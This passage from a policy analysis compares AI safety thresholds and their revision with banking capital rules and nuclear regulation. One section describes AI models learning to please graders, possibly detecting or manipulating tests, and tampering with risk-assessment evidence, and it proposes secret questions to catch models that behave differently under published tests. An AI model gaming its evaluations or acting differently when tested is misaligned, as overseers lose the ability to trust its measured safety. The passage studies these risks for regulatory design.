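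In an October 2024 update, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including choosing the best of several answers and letting the model reason step by step. It thought this was unlikely to have made it greatly underestimate the models' capabilities. It also acknowledged that one round of tests was three days late, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the current model and a dangerous one.

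Anthropic then loosened or removed several of these fixed requirements. The maximum interval between rounds of tests went from three months to six, the sixfold margin became an informal estimate, and a general argument that the model was far enough from the threshold replaced specified tests. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since evaluators had been rushing to meet the deadline and nobody could predict the margin reliably. But outsiders can't check a general argument as easily as a three-month deadline or a sixfold margin.

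Thresholds have also changed. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated research in February, April and July 2026. The July version clarified that AI tools do not meet the threshold if they only keep overall progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. But the change narrowed the definition about a month before the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. The February rewrite also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without a formal threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi finds it odd that the company's core list of threats still omits cyber operations.

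None of this proves gaming. Anthropic activated its biological safeguards before it was sure it needed them, and it declared the research threshold met based on a forecast when it could have waited for results. It made the second decision after the rewrite, when crossing the threshold required a delay only in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic had a clear lead over competitors. That timing fits Anthropic's argument that severe consequences discourage honest declarations, although rapid progress may have left it little choice but to make the declaration.

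### When the model learns to please its grader

Unlike a bond or a reactor, an AI model can also adapt to the test. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader rewards something slightly different from what the developer wants, the model can learn to produce what the grader rewards instead.

In its policy, Anthropic expects to remain able to argue that its models will not carry out sabotage, but it does not guarantee this, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and evaluators would then have to consider whether those systems had tampered with the evidence. These warnings are not evidence that any model has deliberately failed a test for dangerous abilities.

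The effect of learning to please a grader depends on what a test measures. A model trained to get high scores would do its best on a virology exam, which would make it look more dangerous and lead to stronger safeguards. The exam would mislead only if the model had learned that its evaluators preferred a low score. Tests of honesty or refusal, like xAI's, are more likely to mislead because the answer that pleases the grader also makes the model look safe. If regulators fixed such a test in advance and developers trained on something similar, scores could improve without the behavior improving elsewhere. This is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and it seems no one has yet demonstrated it for a regulatory test.

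### What the law fixes and what companies write themselves

Lawmakers have fixed the compute figures that determine which developers have extra duties but have mostly let developers write their own capability thresholds.

| Rule | What the rule fixes | What the developer decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The compute threshold, and the topics that a framework must cover | Its levels of risk, tests and safeguards | The Act is binding. Signing the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance |
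| California's SB 53 | The compute and revenue thresholds, and how much harm counts as a catastrophe | Its capability thresholds and safeguards | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House accord | Deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors | Nearly everything else, until common standards appear | Voluntary |

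The EU's Code comes closest to setting a metric. Its signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. But each company chooses its own levels, so two companies can comply with quite different ones.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law defines a catastrophe numerically but sets no maximum probability for one. A developer can change its framework, including by loosening its thresholds, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

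This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that writes that it will pause at a certain test score can be fined if it doesn't. If it writes that it "may consider" pausing, it is hard to see how it could break that commitment. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found such language in most frameworks for important steps like pausing, and note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. The size of the fine matters too. For a company with $10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum of 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

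Anthropic keeps a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for its legal duties, so its better-known policy is still largely voluntary. This may be why Anthropic could drop the implied pause without apparent legal difficulty.

The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, relies more on people than on thresholds. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If these include common tests, they could become the first shared safety measure for US developers. For now, auditors would have to check each company against rules it largely wrote itself.

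### Should there be a numerical risk limit?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

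These scores are for documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which promotes this style of risk management, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment. They scored the frameworks before Anthropic's February rewrite. The comparison between companies is still useful, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. A lack of known methods therefore can't explain most of the gap between the median and that figure.

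They make two arguments for an explicit risk limit, stated as a probability and a severity. Without one, a company still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see or challenge that level. A stated limit also makes any later weakening obvious. If a company changed its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, everyone would know it now accepted ten times the risk, whereas it is hard to say how much more risk Anthropic accepted by revising its thresholds.

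The main argument against a numerical limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. Suppose an analyst expects one serious attempt at a biological attack every two years, thinks a model adds two percentage points to the chance that an attempt produces a working weapon, and gives such a weapon a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe:

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10^-4 per year

If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of nearly seven in either direction. The range would then be roughly 1.5×10^-5 to 7×10^-4, so a company could defend almost any answer about whether it meets a limit of 10^-4. The analyst has no equivalent of the records on pumps and generators that reactor engineers use, and attackers, unlike pumps, adapt to safeguards.

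A binding limit would also give a developer a strong reason to choose the lower end of that range. Anthropic says it avoids detailed requirements for the related reason that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, but concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as one.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a compromise in which companies would state how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help set their capability thresholds, but would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. This seems the most defensible use of a number at present, because it would open the judgment about acceptable risk to criticism without making a release depend on an estimate that could be wrong by a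 factor of seven. US nuclear regulators took a similar position when they used health objectives to inform their decisions but declined to make them legally binding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since called for US legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit avoids estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but regulators would have to measure how fast AI is improving and how much of that is due to AI. Anthropic redefined its own measure three times this year, and evaluators with access to its confidential data still could not say with confidence whether it had reached a factor of two.

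## Rules that limit gaming and let a metric change

A regulator can discourage gaming by penalizing firms for wrong predictions, adding a second measure or running its own tests. It can keep the metric from going out of date by letting firms propose better ones or by revising the threshold on a schedule. Nearly all the evidence on these remedies comes from banking, and AI lacks some of the conditions that help them work there.

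### Penalties for wrong predictions

A penalty works only if a firm expects to lose more by understating its risk than it saves. Sizova expresses this as a formula. In her simplest case, a bank knows the true chance ω that its investment will fail and reports a chance ω′. It must then hold capital K(ω′), and it pays a penalty T(ω′) if the investment fails. Its payoff is:

1 − K(ω′) − ω × T(ω′)

For the bank to report honestly, a slightly lower report must add as much in expected penalties as it saves in capital:

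K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω)

K′ and T′ are the rates at which the capital requirement and the penalty change as the reported risk rises. For each dollar the bank saves by understating its risk, the penalty must therefore grow by 1/ω dollars, where ω is the chance of failure. That is $4 if the chance is 25%, the lowest in Sizova's numerical example, $100 if it is 1%, and $10,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. A bank cannot pay more than it owns, so for very rare failures no penalty it can pay is large enough.

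The 1996 rule for trading risk mostly avoids this problem because it penalizes a fairly common event, a daily loss above value-at-risk (VaR). Economists disagree about whether its penalties are large enough. Lucas (2001), in *Evaluating the Basle Guidelines for Backtesting Banks' Internal Risk Management Models*, found that banks would tend to under-report their risk and that only much stricter penalties would prevent this. Cuoco and Liu (2006), in *An analysis of VaR-based capital requirements*, modelled a bank that chooses its investments and its reports together. They found that such rules can be very effective at limiting risk and at getting banks to reveal it.

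Whether penalties are large enough to make banks report honestly depends partly on how much banks dislike risk, since smaller penalties are enough for a cautious bank. Sizova concludes from her data that the Basel penalties suit banks that are more cautious than real ones. The evidence that banks short of capital understate VaR also supports Lucas's view, at least for crises.

Harsher penalties would fall on some accurate models by chance, and they would raise a bank's capital requirement just after it had lost money. Ewerhart notes that having simpler rules alongside the models also limits how much a regulator can penalize, presumably because a bank would give up its model if penalties made it more expensive than the simpler rules.

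*Value at Risk and Precommitment* (Daripa and Varotto, 1998) examined a proposal by two Federal Reserve economists, Kupiec and O'Brien, under which supervisors would not need to check banks' models. Each bank would state how much capital it would hold against trading losses over a set period, such as the next quarter, and pay a fine if its losses exceeded that amount. The weakness is that shareholders pay the fine, while a trader who wants to become a star gains from big bets and loses at most a job. Daripa and Varotto suggest putting a bank whose losses exceed its stated amount under a fixed formula for some time, so that traders who like risk lose the freedom to take it. This would deter only traders who expect to stay at the bank.

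A penalty that applies only after an AI catastrophe would have to be very large to deter false risk reports. Suppose a developer can avoid $50 million a year in safeguards by reporting a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 when the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The penalty would have to be at least $50 billion to deter this. The EU's maximum fine, $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, would be enough only if the catastrophe happened about once every six years. At the true risk, there is also a 99% chance that no catastrophe would expose the false report within ten years.

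Penalties could still work for AI if regulators attached them to predictions that outsiders can test often. Suppose a developer predicts that its safeguards will stop 99% of attempts to get dangerous answers, and hired testers make 1,000 independent attempts. About 10 will succeed if the prediction is right, and about 30 if the safeguards stop only 97%. If regulators penalized developers for 20 or more successes, they would wrongly penalize a developer with 99% safeguards about 0.3% of the time and fail to penalize one with 97% safeguards about 2% of the time. But the success rate is another proxy, because it doesn't show how many real attackers there are or what they could do with the answers.

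### The leverage ratio and the output floor

A second measure can limit what a firm gains by gaming the first. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky they are. The output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the PRA's *Output floor* rules, a bank with approved models must calculate its risk-weighted assets using all its approved methods, including those models, and again using standard weights alone. It must then use the first total or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher.

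The table shows a bank with $100 billion of assets that must hold capital of at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets and at least 3% of its total assets. All figures are in billions of dollars, and the example ignores differences in how the two rules define capital.

| | Risk-weighted assets, standard weights | Risk-weighted assets, bank's models | Floor (72.5% of standard) | 8% requirement | 3% leverage requirement | Capital the bank must hold |
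|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank reports honestly | 60 | 50 | 43.5 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| It makes its models more generous | 60 | 36 | 43.5 | 3.48 | 3.00 | 3.48 |
| It also moves into assets with low standard weights | 40 | 24 | 29 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Without the floor, the more lenient models would cut the requirement to $2.88 billion. With the floor, the bank still saves 13% by understating its risk, but it gains nothing by understating it further. The floor doesn't correct errors in the standard weights, such as the low weights on Silicon Valley Bank's long-term bonds, so in those cases the leverage ratio sets the limit.

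Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, shows that a leverage ratio can also make banks report more honestly. If supervisors struggle to detect or punish false reports, a bank with very little capital has little to lose from lying. A leverage requirement makes the owners invest more of their own money, so they bear more of any loss and supervisors can take more from them as a penalty.

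The floor matters more as regulators phase it in. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reports Basel Committee figures showing that the floor would determine the capital requirements of almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. The drawback is that these banks' requirements respond less to risk. If the models in the second row were accurate, the bank could take on 21% more risk, by its own measure, before it needed more capital.

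### Simple and complex measures of bank failure

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England made the best-known case for simple measures in a 2012 speech, published by the BIS. They studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government help. Their risk-based capital ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

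The result was reversed for about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-based ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggested that small banks' risks may be easier to measure, or that the leverage ratio US banks already had to meet may have pushed them into riskier assets that only the risk-based ratio would show. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, found a similar split in 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio predicted failure better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for small ones.

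Later work from the Bank of England supports using several measures together. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (*The more the merrier?*, 2021) tested the leverage ratio, the risk-based ratio, and a funding ratio that compares a bank's stable funding with its long-term assets. They looked for thresholds that would have identified the failed banks with the fewest false alarms. For 76 large banks in 2006, the leverage ratio was the best single predictor and the risk-based ratio the worst. But a combination of all three worked best for catching more than about 80% of the failures. The combination also allowed lower thresholds. To catch 85% of the failures, the leverage ratio needed a threshold of 5% on its own but only 4.15% in the combination.

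Buckmann and colleagues also checked whether Goodhart's law could explain why the risk-based ratio did so badly, since it was the only one of the three that most regulators had used before the crisis. The risk-based ratio was a better predictor than the leverage ratio in North America, where regulators already set both, but a worse one elsewhere. This fits the idea that a measure gets worse once regulators rely on it, but banks in different regions also faced different risks. All these studies rely on the same global crisis, so they are weaker evidence about failures with other causes.

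*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) avoids some of this problem by simulating losses on corporate loans, using default rates from 1920 to 2011. A bank that estimated default probabilities from the past five years had too little capital in about 1% of years, ten times the intended rate, because after a long calm period its data no longer included earlier crises. Under the simple risk weights of 1988, the bank never ran short on the same overall portfolio, but it needed about 50% more capital. The models did better than the simple weights for the riskiest loans. With a floor that kept each estimated default probability at or above half its historical average, the model-based approach covered all losses on loans rated AA to B, generally with less capital than standard weights required. The simulation leaves out gaming, so it supports floors only as protection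 against model error.

### Do crude measures reward riskier assets?

The main objection to the leverage ratio is that a bank can replace safe assets with risky ones without needing more capital. A VoxEU column compares the ratio to building every seawall in the world to the same height, which would make some too low and others needlessly high.

There is good evidence that banks respond in this way. Morgan, Choi and Holcomb compared the 15 US banks subject to a new leverage rule with the 18 next largest. The covered banks moved into riskier securities in 2014, when regulators settled how to calculate the ratio, although they had until 2018 to comply. Liberty Street Economics' *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020) adds that they did not move into riskier loans, perhaps because buying different securities is cheaper and more predictable than finding new borrowers. It also says that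 comparing banks just before and after the 2018 deadline would have missed the change.

The banks' overall risk did not rise, apparently because those the rule constrained most also added capital. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2018) similarly found that a leverage requirement encourages EU banks to take more risk, but that the extra capital should more than make up for it. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use a leverage ratio alone, but a weak reason not to use it as a backstop. The effect also depends on how high the requirement is. In the model in *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2011), a 3% requirement leaves lending rates and volumes essentially unchanged.

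A second measure for AI would help only if it caught dangerous models that the first missed. Suppose a compute threshold identifies 80% of dangerous models and a capability test also identifies 80%. If the two miss models independently, together they identify 96%. If both miss the same small, efficient models, adding the test catches no more. Compute and capability tests look like a reasonable pair because they have different weaknesses. Training a small model to imitate a large one can keep it below a compute threshold but doesn't hide its abilities, and testing a model half-heartedly doesn't change how much compute it used. Using both measures would also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 20% of harmless models, the two together could flag 36%.

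### Tests that the firm does not control

Supervisors have compared banks' models by giving the banks identical hypothetical portfolios, which revealed the threefold gap in capital figures. Such a comparison shows whether a bank's model gives low results, but not whether the bank is gaming the rules. In a 1998 study by Gizycki and Hereford, described by Ewerhart, 22 Australian financial firms calculated VaR for the same hypothetical portfolios. The results varied widely, and Gizycki and Hereford attributed this to overcaution in a number of the models. A supervisor who treated the middle result as correct could have blamed firms whose models were accurate.

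AI regulators could borrow this method by asking every developer to run its own tests for dangerous abilities on the same freely downloadable model. If one developer reported a success rate of 20% and the others about 60%, its testing would probably be too weak, regardless of what its own models could do. This would be fairly cheap, but a developer could put more effort into testing the shared model than its own models.

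Regulators can also keep the test secret. Volkswagen's cars passed the standard emissions test because their software detected it and reduced emissions only while it was running. Researchers found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Similarly, suppose an AI model gives dangerous answers to 1% of 500 published questions but to 8% of 500 new questions of the same kind. That is 5 answers against 40, far too large a difference to be chance. The new questions give the regulator a better estimate and show that the published ones no longer measure the model's general behavior.

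However, secret questions don't stay secret for long. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them, so the regulator needs either new questions for each test or a way to test the model privately. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the questions, and changing the questions makes results harder to compare from year to year.

Secret questions work best when the developer wants a high score, as in a test of honesty or refusal. In a test for dangerous abilities, the developer benefits from a low score, which it can get by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. To prevent this, outside evaluators have to run the test, on a version of the model without safeguards and with enough time and computing power. They also need permission to publish what they find.

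METR had some of this access at Anthropic in late 2026, but Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the published version of METR's October assessment, so other experts could not properly check its conclusion.

An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits pays it and can choose whether to hire it again. Rating agencies had the same incentive when issuers paid them, and so would the auditors that companies agreed to hire under the White House accord. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer a fee. The European Commission can evaluate models directly, which avoids the conflict but requires it to have enough experts.

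### Metrics that firms propose

The new US reactor rule, Part 53, lets each applicant propose its own measure of total risk. The main advantage is that the measure can fit the technology being assessed. In AI, for example, a test of how well a chatbot advises novices reveals little about a system that designs proteins, and that system's developer probably knows better than a regulator which test would be useful.

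A developer that can choose its own metric may propose whichever one makes its system look safest. Suppose there are five reasonable metrics, and each has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system. If the errors are independent, a developer that tries all five has a 67% chance of finding at least one that passes its unsafe system. The regulator should therefore approve the metric and its threshold before the developer has any results.

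Metrics that differ from firm to firm are also hard to compare. If one developer reports that novices completed 20% of a laboratory task with its model, and another that experts gave its model's plans 60 points out of 100, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. A regulator could require every developer to report one common measure alongside its own, even if no decision depended on the common one. The output floor serves a similar purpose in banking, because banks that use their own models must also calculate the standard weights.

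Judging each firm's metric takes a lot of expertise. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters, and argued that approving such models made it harder to separate the bank's judgment from the regulator's. In 1980, the United Kingdom had about one financial regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance, and by 2011 it had about one for every 300. Internal models explain only part of that growth, but reviewing them is the kind of work a regulator takes on when it stops using a simple formula.

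AI regulators have far fewer people. If reviewing a metric took four specialists three months, reviewing one for each of the roughly 30 models above the EU's compute threshold would take 30 person-years, or most of a year's work for the European Commission's 36-person evaluation unit. Letting developers propose metrics is therefore more practical for a few unusual systems than as the general rule, at least until the regulator has a larger staff.

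### Expiry dates, delegated powers and automatic adjustment

Even a well-chosen threshold needs revision. The blog Money and Banking, which argued in September 2025 against lowering the leverage requirement for the largest US banks, notes that these banks' average leverage ratio peaked in 2016 and then fell. It suggests that the banks needed several years to learn how to take more risk without adding capital. The revision procedure determines how quickly a regulator can respond and who can influence the response.

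Erben and colleagues compare fixed reviews, continuous assessment and automatic adjustment for the EU's compute threshold. The table adds expiry dates.

| Procedure | What happens if nobody acts | Main advantage | How a firm could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses | Lawmakers have to reconsider it | Delay the decision until the rule lapses |
| Review at fixed intervals | The old threshold stays | Developers can plan, and experts have time to collect evidence | Time its training around the reviews, and choose what to disclose before them |
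| Continuous assessment, with delegated power to change the threshold | The old threshold stays | The regulator can respond quickly to a breakthrough | Disclose a new ability when a change in the threshold would hurt competitors |
| Automatic adjustment | The threshold still moves | No one has to agree on a new number | Influence the data that set the threshold |

An expiry date prevents an outdated rule from staying in force by default, but it can also remove a rule that is still useful. It also helps the rule's opponents, who only have to block its renewal. It would be safer to replace an expired threshold with a default chosen in advance, such as a stricter threshold that developers would have good reason to want updated.

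A rule could automatically set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25. If a leading company then announced a run of 2×10^27, the threshold would rise to 2×10^26, and a competitor's model trained with 10^26 FLOP would no longer trigger the extra duties, though it would be no less capable. A company could also keep a large run secret to hold the threshold down and keep more of its competitors subject to those duties. The formula would also not account for improvements in training methods.

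A regulator that reviews a threshold at fixed intervals has to predict what will change before the next review. Training compute has recently been doubling roughly every six months, so a threshold that must last that long has to allow for a doubling. The number of models above a threshold is much harder to predict. Across three dates up to August 2026, the confidence intervals in Erben and colleagues' forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP.

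They tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because it would build expertise and could notice a breakthrough between reviews. The drawback is uncertainty for developers, since a model could become subject to new duties in the middle of training. To reduce this risk, they suggest publishing likely future thresholds and setting a minimum time between changes, except in emergencies. Training typically takes two to six months, so a year's notice would cover most projects already under way.

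The EU already has the legal power to take this approach but has left its compute threshold unchanged for three years. A fast procedure therefore isn't enough without a duty to publish a decision and the reasons for it, including a decision to keep the threshold as it is.

Easy revision also encourages lobbying. Suppose a weaker threshold would save a company $200 million. A $5 million campaign is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a change by 3 percentage points. Many more campaigns will have that much effect if one agency can change the threshold within months than if only a new law can change it.

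According to *Do Not Blame Basel* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, the European Commission's 2026 consultation on banking competitiveness gave the industry an opportunity to ask for a weaker output floor. CEPS opposes weakening the floor because banks' risk-weighted assets still differ by more than their portfolios can explain, which is the problem the floor was meant to address. It also rejects the US proposal of March 2026 as a precedent, because that proposal would remove most of the credit models that the floor is meant to limit.

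International competition adds to the pressure to loosen rules, though its effect may have limits. *Global financial centre and its regulators* (Cañón Salazar, Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2025) models regulators that each want their own financial center to grow. In the model, regulators loosen their rules somewhat to compete, but not as far as banks would like if a crisis would be very costly. This is reassuring for AI only if the country that sets a weak threshold would bear much of the harm, because a regulator has less reason to stop loosening when the harm would fall mostly on other countries.

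One protection is to make a threshold easier to tighten than to loosen, for example by requiring a longer delay and published evidence before any loosening. This would hinder quiet weakenings such as the repeated redefinition of Anthropic's research threshold in 2026. But it could keep an outdated number in place. Several experts recommend raising the EU's compute threshold, for example, and this rule would slow that change because it is technically a loosening. A better test is whether a change serves the threshold's stated purpose. If the law says the threshold should identify the 15 most advanced models, anyone can count the models above it and see whether the threshold needs to move.
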